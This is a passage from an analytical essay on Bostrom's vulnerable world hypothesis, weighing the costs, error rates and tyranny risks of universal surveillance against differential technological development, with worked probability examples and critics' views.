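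Restraining states in an emergency is harder still. A camera network can sit unused until it is needed, but an authority that might have to overrule a great power needs credible means of doing so before the emergency begins. A dominant superpower could act faster than negotiators, but Bostrom observes that a world containing one would already have a weak form of global governance. That dominance would therefore have to exist before the dangerous discovery.

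Post-quantum cryptography is the best example so far of a response that people built before they needed it, and it avoids most of the problems with such responses. It does no harm while unused, each organization can install it without waiting for the others, and engineers can test it without monitoring anyone. Its designers correctly identified what needed protecting, although they expected a different attacker.

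Bostrom's case for a general standby system is strongest for dangers like easy nukes, which nobody could have foreseen. Surveillance of everyone would not require foresight, provided it could pick out the few people building a bomb.

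## Whether universal surveillance would work

Bostrom calls his version of such a system the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck. Its cameras and microphones cover every direction and continuously upload what they record, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing, including hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, and send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Encryption would not hide messages from the system, because the cameras would record what people typed and read.

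### What it would cost

Bostrom calculates that if it cost about $140 a year to watch one person, watching everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The world had about 7.7 billion people when he wrote, so the total would have been about $1.1 trillion. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), world output in 2019 was $88.5 trillion at market exchange rates and $140.6 trillion at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. The system would have cost 1.2 per cent of output at market exchange rates and 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity, so Bostrom's claim held only on the second measure. With the IMF's projections for 2026, it holds on both, at about 0.9 and 0.5 per cent.

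Market exchange rates are better for pricing cameras and chips, which sell for similar amounts everywhere, while purchasing power parity is better for the wages of local officers. By either measure, the share of output that countries would have to spend varies widely around the world average. A country that produces $1,000 per person would have to spend 14 per cent of its output on surveillance, so richer states would probably have to pay for it.

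The $140 is an assumption, and current prices are higher. Brookings' *Decades later, electronic monitoring of offenders is still prone to failure* puts the usual charge for wearing an ankle tag in the United States at $10 to $15 a day, or at least $3,650 a year. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union estimates that AI can analyse video for roughly 10 cents an hour, or about $580 a year for someone awake 16 hours a day. In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculated that AI could process one frame every ten seconds from all 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States for about $30 billion a year, or $300 per camera. He added that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper each year. If that continues, the machine analysis could soon cost much less than $140. But one frame every ten seconds could miss much of what a bomb-maker does, and analysing one every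 second would cost ten times as much.

Bostrom thinks the system might save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. The evidence from much weaker systems is modest. Police ran fixed facial-recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. Crime there fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the same months a year earlier, according to the IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London* (2026), though some of that fall may have had other causes.

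### One flag in a thousand

If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people were plotting mass destruction, a system that flagged 99.9 per cent of plotters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 7,992 plotters and about 8 million innocent people. Only about one in a thousand people flagged would be a plotter, even though the system classified 99.9 per cent of people correctly, because innocent people would outnumber plotters by about a million to one.

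In general, if a fraction *b* of the population are plotters (the "base rate"), and the system flags a fraction *s* of plotters and *f* of innocent people, then

share of flags that are right = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When plotters are this rare, false flags far outnumber true ones unless *f* is extremely small. Even if *f* were cut tenfold, to 0.01 per cent, the system would still flag about a hundred innocent people for every plotter.

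The system also misses eight plotters. If each destroyed a city and killed a million people, 8 million would die, far below Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. Unhindered, 8,000 attackers would pass that threshold several times over. A system that stopped 99.9 per cent of plotters could therefore save civilization from city-scale attacks.

Universal surveillance would almost certainly fail if one attack were enough to cause a catastrophe. If the system had a 99.9 per cent chance of catching each plotter, its chance of catching all 8,000 would be 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching them all, it could miss no more than about one plotter in 76,000.

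A second check can reduce either kind of error, but it increases the other. The table assumes that both checks are as accurate as the one above and that their errors are independent.

| | Innocent people flagged | Plotters missed, on average | Share of flags that are right | Chance that no plotter is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 8 million | 8 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Two checks, both must flag | 8,000 | 16 | 50% | Almost zero |
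| Two checks, either may flag | 16 million | 0.008 | 0.05% | 99.2% |

If one attack could be fatal, a government would have to act on a flag from either check and accept 16 million false alarms. It is also optimistic to assume that the checks are independent, because somebody whose work on a pathogen looks like home brewing may fool both for the same reason.

### What happens after a flag

Whether millions of false flags would be tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Bostrom mentions locking up anyone with more than a 1 per cent probability of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that people who had seen a few cities destroyed would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. If only one flag in a thousand were correct, a government that imprisoned everyone flagged would lock up about a thousand innocent people for every plotter, ten times as many.

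A short call through the tag is much easier to accept. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people every day, the average person would get a call about once every three years. At five minutes each, 8 million calls a day would occupy about 83,000 officers, a small number for the whole world. But a five-minute call might not reveal whether someone's flasks contained beer or a virus. If each flag took an officer a working week to resolve, the system would need 40 million officers.

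Real monitoring produces far more alarms than this. In a single month, 21 American agencies logged 256,408 alarms from 26,343 tagged offenders, or about one per person every three days, according to the Associated Press' *Some ankle bracelet alarms go unchecked* (2013). Delaware's 31 field officers handled 514 a day. Audits of several programmes found that officers had failed to investigate alarms, even from offenders with many violations. Chapman and Frazier report in *False alarms* that more than 80 per cent of ankle-monitor alerts in Cook County, Illinois, were bogus. If freedom tags set off alarms as often as the 21 agencies' tags did, spending five minutes checking each alarm would take 27 million officers.

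Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could share the work. The system would send an anonymized clip to 100 people chosen at random, and the authorities would see it if at least ten thought it suspicious. If each viewer independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to an innocent clip, the vote would clear about 97 per cent of such clips. At 10 per cent, more than half would go to the authorities. Because the threshold is low, a genuine plot would almost always reach the authorities even if only one viewer in five recognized it. But a hundred viewers with no training in biology might all miss the same thing. They would also need to know what a plot looks like, and in a world of easy nukes that would mean teaching the public how to arrange the glass, metal and battery to make a bomb.

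Bostrom also suggests tagging only "individuals of heightened concern". If a list held 1 per cent of the population and included 90 per cent of the plotters, about one flag in twelve would identify a real plotter. That is a great improvement, but the 800 plotters missing from the list would go untagged.

### The record of real programmes

No government has tried anything like the Panopticon, and the closest programmes have done much better at finding known people than at discovering unknown plotters.

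London's police report very few false alarms from cameras that compare passing faces with a watch-list. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the cameras scanned more than three million faces in a year and gave ten false alerts, and the deployments led to 962 arrests. At that rate, one scan of 8 billion people would produce about 27,000 false alerts, compared with 8 million in the calculation above. The rate is lower largely because the software only has to decide whether a face matches one on the watch-list, which had about 16,800 names in January 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). A future attacker whom nobody suspects would not be on the list. The false-alert rate also excludes wanted people who walked past unrecognized.

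The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that automatically identifying unknown terrorists from large databases was neither feasible nor desirable as a goal. Unusual patterns come far more often from innocent activities than from plots, so false leads would overwhelm investigators. Banks use similar methods successfully against fraud, but they have many confirmed cases to learn from, whereas terrorists are so rare that analysts seldom find out which of their guesses were right. Banks also have fairly complete records, can telephone customers to clear up mistakes, and can tolerate missing some fraud.

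The committee saw more value in searching for patterns that investigators already had reason to suspect. It thought these searches could also put terrorists at a disadvantage by pushing them into new and unproven methods. But it warned that testing a system on past attacks cannot show how it would handle an unprecedented one. An attack using a black ball technology would be unprecedented. Watching people's behaviour for signs of intent looked even less promising. Scientific support was strongest for detecting simple emotions, weak for detecting deception, and nonexistent for detecting terrorist intent.

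After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies, an independent oversight board examined the results. Its chairman, David Medine, told Congress that the board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. They were more useful for tracing the contacts of known suspects, although this mostly duplicated the FBI's work.

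A British review, *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016), was much more favourable. Anderson and his team examined about 60 case studies and questioned some 85 intelligence officials. He found a proven operational case for three of the four powers under review, including intercepting communications in bulk and holding large sets of personal data. The alternatives were often slower, more dangerous or less effective. His terms of reference left it to Parliament to decide whether the powers were proportionate.

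The two findings are compatible, because the British powers were much broader than a collection of American call records. The agencies also chose the British case studies, so those cases can show that a power has sometimes helped but not how often it fails. Neither review estimated what fraction of all plots the programmes caught. That fraction is the most important figure for a Type-1 vulnerability, but it would be hard to measure because nobody can count the plots that went unnoticed and came to nothing.

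### What AI changes

The National Research Council's committee was writing about the technology of 2008, when software could search records but could interpret little of what cameras recorded. People can now ask AI questions about video footage in ordinary language and get answers, according to Schneier's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026). China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, and AI increasingly analyses their footage, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026).

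This weakens part of the committee's argument. A freedom tag would not need to infer murderous intent from telephone calls or facial expressions if it could detect its wearer assembling a weapon. The committee considered capability easier to judge than intent, because people reveal capability when they acquire materials or training. A system that follows written instructions might also need few past examples. As soon as somebody discovered a black ball, officials could describe the dangerous preparations and start searching for them.

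No one knows how accurately AI would do this across billions of lives. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* describes how weapon detectors in American schools have mistaken notebooks for weapons and missed real weapons. Newer models may well do better, but someone building a bomb would try to hide it from the camera.

### Which attacks it could stop

The odds improve greatly when preparation takes a long time. With only a 30 per cent chance of noticing a plot on any given day, the system would catch 99.998 per cent of month-long plots and have an 84 per cent chance of catching all 8,000. It would catch only 30 per cent of plots that took one day. This calculation again assumes that the chance of detection each day is independent, but a plotter who looks like a home brewer on the first day will probably look like one on the thirtieth.

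Even perfect detection fails if an attack takes very little time to prepare. Suppose an AI takes two minutes to recognize that someone is building a bomb, an officer takes three to confirm it, and the police take ten to arrive. Anyone who can finish the bomb in less than 15 minutes will succeed unless the officer can talk them out of it.

Surveillance would also work better against groups than against individuals. If each of five conspirators independently had an even chance of escaping notice, all five would escape only about 3 per cent of the time. Surveillance could also deter potential accomplices, who may fear being caught even if the plotter does not. *GPS and DV*, by Erez, Ibarra and colleagues, found that people accused of domestic violence who wore satellite tags in one Midwestern programme were less likely to be arrested again.

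A slow plot that requires specialized equipment is therefore the easiest for universal surveillance to stop, but governments could often do so more cheaply by watching the equipment's suppliers, as they are starting to do with synthetic DNA. Universal surveillance would add most where preparation is slow and looks distinctive but uses materials that anyone can buy. If the preparation also looks ordinary, there would be more false alarms. Almost everyone handles glass, metal and batteries, so in a world of easy nukes the AI would have to recognize one particular arrangement of them, which might be hidden from view.

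The system's own staff are a further weakness. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a staff of 27 million would include about 27 such people, and more if they sought out the job. In Bostrom's scenario, both AI and human supervisors watch the officers, which should help, but a supervisor or an engineer could also be a plotter.

States that refused to take part could weaken the system more than its errors would. If they held just 1 per cent of the world's people, about 80 plotters would go unmonitored, ten times as many as the system would miss everywhere else. Border checks might catch some of them as they left, but a contagious pathogen released at home could still spread abroad.

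## The dangers of the remedy

If universal surveillance worked and some authority could make every state take part, whoever controlled that authority would have more power than any ruler in history. Bostrom accepts that despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to find and punish anyone who lived or thought differently. Some of his critics think the remedy could do more harm than a black ball.

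### Tyranny without a rival

The economist Bryan Caplan made the most serious objection in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to remake how their subjects think and live, and in the twentieth century they killed more than 100 million civilians. But the main ones did not last long, and Caplan asks whether that was luck.

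Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after 12 years. Stalin and Mao held power securely until they died, even while millions of their subjects starved. Totalitarian rule softened in the Soviet Union and China only when new leaders were unwilling to continue it. Caplan thinks such leaders lost faith largely because senior officials could see for themselves that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off from such comparisons, as North Korea has done, but it then falls behind in technology, and its neighbours may one day be strong enough to overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone, and its officials would see no evidence that people could live better.

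Caplan puts the chance that such a government will emerge in the next thousand years, and last for at least a thousand, at 5 per cent. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He offers these as guesses, and admitted on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a lasting totalitarian regime at below 1 per cent over roughly the next century. The two guesses are similar, since Caplan's 5 per cent, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5 per cent a century.

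In correspondence that Caplan reports, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan expects any world government to begin as a democracy, but if it decayed, nobody outside could help. Progress in AI has strengthened Bostrom's argument, because AI might let a dictator solve the problem of succession within a single country. 80,000 Hours describes a ruler who leaves an AI system in control of the army and the police, with instructions to pursue the same goals forever. Keeping the world divided would not prevent this, although it would leave people elsewhere free to resist.

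Caplan's argument counts more against global governance than against surveillance. He thinks better surveillance would help a regime root out dissent but probably would not make it last longer, because the real danger to such regimes came from secret doubters within the ruling party. A freedom tag might expose some of those doubters too, since it would record what officials said at home.

### A single point of failure

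Protecting the world from a black ball requires every state to be reliable, but one free country may be enough to shelter refugees from tyranny and show everyone else an alternative.

If ten countries of equal size each had an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, the chance that all ten would do so would be 1 in 10 billion. If a single government with the same 10 per cent chance replaced them, everyone would have a 10 per cent chance of living under tyranny at the same time. On average, a tenth of humanity would live under tyranny in both cases, but if the single government became a tyranny, there would be no outsiders to help end it. The figure of 1 in 10 billion is far too low for real countries, because they influence one another, as the spread of fascism in Europe between the world wars showed.

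A world government could also fail through ignorance. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such a government might be slow to notice a black ball, although it could act quickly on a danger it took seriously, as Stalin did when he wanted a nuclear bomb.

Bostrom's argument requires only a narrow authority, but Caplan doubts that it would stay narrow. He predicts that a world environmental agency strong enough to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. An agency that had to monitor what people did at home seems even more likely to expand in this way.

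### Speech and inquiry under observation

Bostrom thinks people might become guarded and conventional if they believed everything they did was on record. A provocative remark could make someone the target of an outrage mob or leave a permanent mark on their résumé, so many people might keep to opinions nobody would object to.

Nobody knows how much people would censor themselves if they wore cameras around their necks. They might do it constantly, or they might get used to the cameras. Much would probably depend on who they thought might see the recordings. A system that deleted everything unrelated to weapons would give people less reason to be careful than one whose records a future government could search.

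Bostrom also suggests that surveillance could increase trust, because people would have less reason to fear each other. It could discourage dissent at the same time. A shopkeeper might trust strangers more because the police would catch any thief, but still avoid criticizing the government within range of a camera.

Discouraging research could also weaken protection against black balls. A biologist who studies how pathogens spread has to read much the same papers as someone planning to release one. If innocent researchers avoided the subject for fear of a police visit, fewer people would work on vaccines.

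### The Ye Wenjie effect

Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy the world. He names the proposal after Ye Wenjie, a physicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Years later, she ignores a warning not to reply to a message from another planet and invites its inhabitants to invade. If Ćirković is right, surveillance could start a vicious circle in which creeping repression creates more people who want to destroy the world, and governments respond with more repression. He would try to break the circle by opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalizing the people they have damaged.

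Ćirković supports this with a novel and a general argument, not data. The best-known real groups do not fit the pattern very well, since Aum Shinrikyo developed in democratic Japan and RISE in the United States. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire whose radicalism comes from environmentalism. But Ćirković claims only that repression produces some of the residual, and these cases cannot rule that out.

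A modest effect could matter a great deal if a single attack were enough to cause devastation. A system that missed one plotter in 76,000 would have about a 90 per cent chance of stopping every one of 8,000 plotters. If the system's harshness tripled their number, that chance would fall to about 73 per cent. If each weapon could destroy one city, civilization could survive a few more successful attacks, and the extra plotters would do less to weaken the case for surveillance.

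### Emergency powers in humanity's name

In international relations, "securitization" means that leaders present something as a threat to survival and so win acceptance for measures that ordinary politics would reject. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) applies the idea to proposals for protecting all of humanity, and asks who would define humanity and decide what its protection required. Powerful people have excluded others from "humanity" by classing them as savages, and states have justified wars by claiming to protect human life. Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would promote "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

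They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may only be a condition that makes future harm possible. Cremer and Kemp had already criticized Bostrom's paper for blurring the two. The distinction matters because emergency powers against a particular enemy can lapse when the enemy is defeated, while powers against a possible black ball have no natural end, since nobody can show that no black balls remain in the urn.

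Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. That is a fair reading of Bostrom's paper, but somebody has to judge how large the threat is, and a government that gains power by declaring an emergency has a reason to exaggerate. Bostrom also remarks that one dominant superpower could provide the necessary governance, by means that need not be fully legitimate, which is almost exactly what Hobson and Corry fear. Their objection does not reduce the threat from a pathogen, but it is a good reason to keep the people who declare an emergency separate from those who would gain power from it.

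### Whether the remedy could add to the danger

Most of these objections set freedom against safety, but the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would probably fail even on safety and would increase existential risk overall. It would have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and suppress any invention that might create a rival, including inventions that protect people. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom suggests that a world authority might keep nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rebuild its own, and his Panopticon relies on AI that watches everyone.

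Tabarrok adds that a government able to solve a problem may still choose not to. Many states subsidize fossil fuels and wasteful farming, even though they could stop, because the subsidies benefit well-organized groups. A world government would face the same pressures with less competition.

This usefully corrects the idea that global coordination becomes easy once somebody has the power to impose it, but farm subsidies are a weak analogy for a black ball. Rulers can live comfortably with inefficient agriculture, whereas a pathogen that killed billions would threaten them and their families. Even a corrupt world government would therefore have some selfish reason to prevent such a catastrophe, but it would have much less reason to protect people from its own officials.

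Bostrom describes in a note how a regime could itself cause devastation. Mass killing usually harms a ruler today because it provokes revolts and wrecks the economy. If an AI police force could suppress any revolt and robots could replace workers, several governments might kill enough of their own people, in total, to pass the threshold of civilizational devastation. He thinks rulers would often have less motive to do this, because automation would have made them rich and the police would have made them secure.

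### Reasons to accept the risk

Someone who distrusts governments may still conclude that individuals are the greater danger. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) calls this the one important argument against libertarianism that he finds hard to answer. Technologies tend to become more powerful and easier to use, and people can nearly always turn them to harmful ends. Huemer reasons that if this continues long enough, a single person will be able to destroy everything cheaply, and among 8 billion people somebody will want to.

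Huemer argues for close monitoring of everyone, above all of officials. Despite his title, he does not defend concentration camps or a ban on criticizing the government. When a reader objected that the state is itself an existential risk, he agreed, but replied that this does not remove the danger from individuals. He supports monitoring by finding fault with targeted restrictions and defensive technology, then leaves a blank for "a better alternative" and asks readers to fill it in. His argument therefore shows at most that the other options are inadequate, and monitoring could be inadequate too. The damage that small groups can do has also not so far grown as he projects.

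One of Bostrom's replies to the fear of totalitarianism is that a careful project begun in a calm period might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a crisis in which governments would rush to build a system, and a 20 per cent chance that such a system would become a tyranny. Waiting then carries a 6 per cent risk of tyranny. A careful system with a 4 per cent risk would be safer, provided that the crisis did not corrupt it. If the chance of a crisis were only 10 per cent, waiting would carry a 2 per cent risk, half that of the careful system.

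Rules limiting the use of surveillance could be abandoned once the cameras are in place. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that cameras in homes, even if officials used them scrupulously for years, would be hard to dismantle and too useful if the wrong people later took power. A frightened government that inherited such a network might abandon the rules in a week, whereas installing the cameras from scratch would take years. Technical safeguards could make the rules harder to abandon.

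Bostrom also replies that even if the project did make totalitarianism more likely, the added risk might be worth accepting. Caplan agrees in principle that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. But he doubts that this condition is often met, because many problems that once seemed intolerable turned out to be less bad than their radical cures.

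### Weighing the two dangers

A simple inequality captures what they disagree about. Let *p* be the chance that the world faces a vulnerability that would otherwise end in devastation, and *s* the share of that danger that the remedy would remove. Let *q* be the chance of lasting tyranny that the remedy adds, and *v* how bad such a tyranny would be compared with devastation. The remedy is favoured if

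*p* × *s* > *q* × *v*

If *p* is 10 per cent, *s* is 0.5 and *v* is 2, the left side is 0.05, so *q* must stay below 2.5 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and the limit on *q* depends heavily on them.

| *p* | *s* | *v* | *q* must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 100 | 0.05% |

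The third row shows what happens if targeted measures have already removed four-fifths of a 10 per cent danger. Tabarrok in effect argues that *s* is close to zero or negative, in which case no *q* above zero would be acceptable.

The least certain numbers are *q* and *v*. Nobody has observed a world government or universal surveillance, so there are no past cases from which to estimate *q*. Caplan's estimate is almost 25 percentage points higher for a world with one country than for a world with as many as now. If unification caused all of that difference, *q* would be about ten times the limit in the first row. But his estimates cover a thousand years, over which *p* would presumably be higher too, and the remedy might not require countries to merge. The 80,000 Hours estimate of less than 1 per cent cannot be used for *q*, because it does not assume that anyone adopts the remedy.

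The value of *v* depends on how long the tyranny lasts and on moral judgement. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people within four years. A world regime that killed the same share would exceed the 15 per cent threshold, so *v* could be above 1 even if the regime soon fell. 80,000 Hours thinks a regime that never fell could be as bad as extinction or worse. Civilization might recover from the death of 15 per cent of humanity, so *v* could then be 100 or more. If the black ball would instead kill everyone, *v* might be close to 1.

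The value of *p* is nearly as uncertain, because no test can show what is left in the urn. Engineers could at least estimate part of *s* by testing how well a system detects staged plots.

The inequality also leaves out effects that would occur even without a tyranny. Self-censorship and the arrest of innocent people belong on the right side, and less crime and fewer wars on the left. If the net harm of these effects equalled 1 per cent of a devastation, the limit in the first row would fall from 2.5 to 2 per cent.

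### Whose consent

Even if a government meant well and calculated that universal surveillance would do more good than harm, it would still need the right to put a camera on everyone. Authority over states usually rests on treaties, but 80,000 Hours cites a count that classes about half of the world's countries as autocracies. Their rulers could, perhaps gladly, sign away the privacy of people who had never had a say.

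A worldwide vote would include those people but raise other problems. India and China have more than a third of the world's population, so smaller nations might feel that foreigners had imposed the result on them. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that a world government would worsen the problem of voter ignorance, and that people it harmed could not "vote with their feet". The second point undermines John Locke's seventeenth-century argument that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it, because staying is weak evidence of consent if there is nowhere else to go.

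Bostrom limits preventive policing to acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. But people can condemn an act without agreeing to be watched constantly to prevent it. Nearly everyone condemns murder, for example, but most people would still object to having a police officer in their bedroom to prevent it.

Unanimous consent is impossible because the apocalyptic residual would refuse. Individual states could not have a veto either if, as Bostrom says of the pathogen that kills billions, even one state without controls would be unacceptable. The authority would have to coerce some people who had reasonably refused. Its best justification would be self-defence, on the ground that those who refuse expose everyone else to a risk of death.

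Self-defence is a strong justification when the danger is real and others can verify it. But in the easy-nukes scenario, the government cannot explain the danger without teaching people how to build the bomb. The public would therefore have to take officials' word that the danger justifies giving them the most intrusive powers in history.

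## Developing protective technology first

Officials would have less reason to ask for such powers if a defence were already in use when a dangerous technology arrived. Bostrom proposed aiming for this in *Existential Risks* (2002), 17 years before he published the vulnerable world hypothesis. His principle of differential technological development is to try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He considered bans weak because somebody will probably develop a technology that is profitable and needs no rare materials or large factories, and a single breach could be fatal. Governments and funders can still influence how quickly, and sometimes in what order, technologies arrive.

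Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turn the principle into an aid for research policy. For any technology that increases risk, they look for others that could reduce it:

- *Safety technologies* change the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does when engineers fit it to a coal-fired power station.
- *Defensive technologies* leave the risky technology as it is but limit the harm, as a vaccine does.
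- *Substitute technologies* provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

Sandbrink et al. offer developing protective technology first as a way to find options, which governments should then weigh as part of wider regulation. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of their paper, cites clean energy as evidence that this approach can work.

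### Why the order matters

Developing protective technology first can reduce risk even if people will eventually invent everything, because the world is in danger only while it has a weapon and lacks a defence against it. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg discusses Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually develop at least all important basic capabilities unless research effectively stops.

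Suppose a weapon brings a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe in every year without a defence. If the defence arrives ten years after the weapon, the total risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent. If it arrives after three years, the risk is 6 per cent. Governments could achieve this reduction by delaying the weapon by seven years, or researchers could achieve it by finishing the defence seven years sooner. Delaying both by seven years would leave the risk at 18 per cent.

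The gap closes only when people use the defence, which can be long after its invention. In the 1960s the US government ordered electronic locks for its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks and took many years to adopt them fully, and may then have set the codes to all zeros.

History could also have gone better if some technologies had arrived in a different order. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the huge epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

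### Slowing down and speeding up

Sandberg reviews past attempts to restrict technologies and finds that they tended to work when the technology needed large, visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when one authority could decide and enforce. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. Bans on human cloning have held mainly because few people want it. American export controls on strong encryption largely failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. A Type-1 black ball would be cheap, portable and easy to hide, which makes it more like encryption than cloning. Slowing development is therefore least reliable for the technologies that would make individuals most dangerous.

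Nielsen (2024) argues in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that Bostrom dismissed imperfect bans too quickly. Such bans can be worth having, just as house locks are even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Even without a direct ban, public opposition seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some nuclear technologies by making them too expensive to develop.

A partial slowdown may gain little time, though. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 paper on pacing AI, gives a formula for the delay. If research resources stayed constant and progress were proportional to them, halving the share that goes into research would move a milestone from three years away to six. If the resources doubled every year, the same cut would move it only to about three years and eleven months.

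A slowdown also fails if even one capable laboratory carries on. Slowing a technology that rivals want therefore requires much the same coordination that the principle was supposed to make less necessary.

Speeding up a defence is easier than slowing a dangerous technology because, as Sandberg points out, one willing funder may be enough. If 20 funders each independently have a 10 per cent chance of backing a useful project, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will. Researchers also welcome new money, whereas they resist cuts, but this advantage disappears if the money for the defence comes from another field's budget.

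Solar power is Sandberg's main peaceful example. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings would cut it by 89 per cent. Early support therefore made panels cheaper for later buyers.

But solar power had a head start that a defence against an unknown weapon would lack. Sandberg argues that technological fixes work best when they act directly on the cause of a problem, when people can agree on whether they have worked, and when engineers can improve something that already exists. A defence against a danger that nobody has identified can't meet any of these conditions.

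### Foreseeing which technologies are dangerous

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know enough about its effects to do so wisely. By the time they know, industries depend on it and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 as a safe substitute for refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable, and more than 40 years passed before anyone warned that they could damage the ozone layer.

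Governments can miss even the military uses of research. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, so he published it, and American engineers used a translation when designing the stealth bomber.

Sandberg thinks foresight is more reliable when a danger follows from a technology's defining features, when the technology improves gradually, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. For example, physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than any earlier explosive because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Bostrom considers it fairly obvious that scientists should not work on biological weapons and should think twice before improving DNA synthesis machines, and that funders should support outbreak monitoring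 and better ways of detecting secret weapons programmes.

Nielsen finds that well-informed people disagree about many other cases, often because each thinks the answer is obvious. A missile shield protects cities, but it could also make a first strike more tempting. Geoengineering could limit global warming, but it could also disrupt the Indian monsoon. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Bostrom also favoured developing superintelligence early, partly because it could help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

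Nielsen concludes that independent evaluators should regularly reassess which technologies count as protective. Most of the disputed technologies are powerful and have many uses. There is much less doubt about narrower ones, such as flame-retardant building materials. A funder who supports only narrow technologies will probably make fewer mistakes, but may neglect broader ones that matter more.

Ćirković proposes to escape Collingridge's dilemma by mapping possible technologies before anyone builds them. He compares the map to a good mechanic's mental picture of a car, which leaves out most of the detail but shows what each group of parts does and which parts are likely to fail. To make the map, researchers could combine expert surveys, patent records and simulations, using methods that allow for vague or conflicting judgements.

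Ćirković himself raises the objection that there are too many possibilities to map, and that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only faint connections to existing knowledge. He answers that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible, as Orville Wright did when he said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković therefore puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. But a sceptic can accept that mapping is possible and still object that a map could show thousands of technologies correctly and omit the one black ball.

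A good map could also be dangerous to publish. Nielsen suggests that naming a destructive technology can be almost enough to bring it about. For example, a physicist who read Ted Taylor's interview about crude nuclear bombs then worked out a design. Nielsen also thinks early warnings about AI inspired several power-oriented people to start what became the leading AI companies. In the easy-nukes scenario, an entry that identified the danger precisely would tell readers how to make the weapon. The mapmakers could publish only broad areas of concern and keep the details secret, but they would then face Szilard's problem of persuading other scientists to avoid something without saying what it is.

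### Who pays for protection

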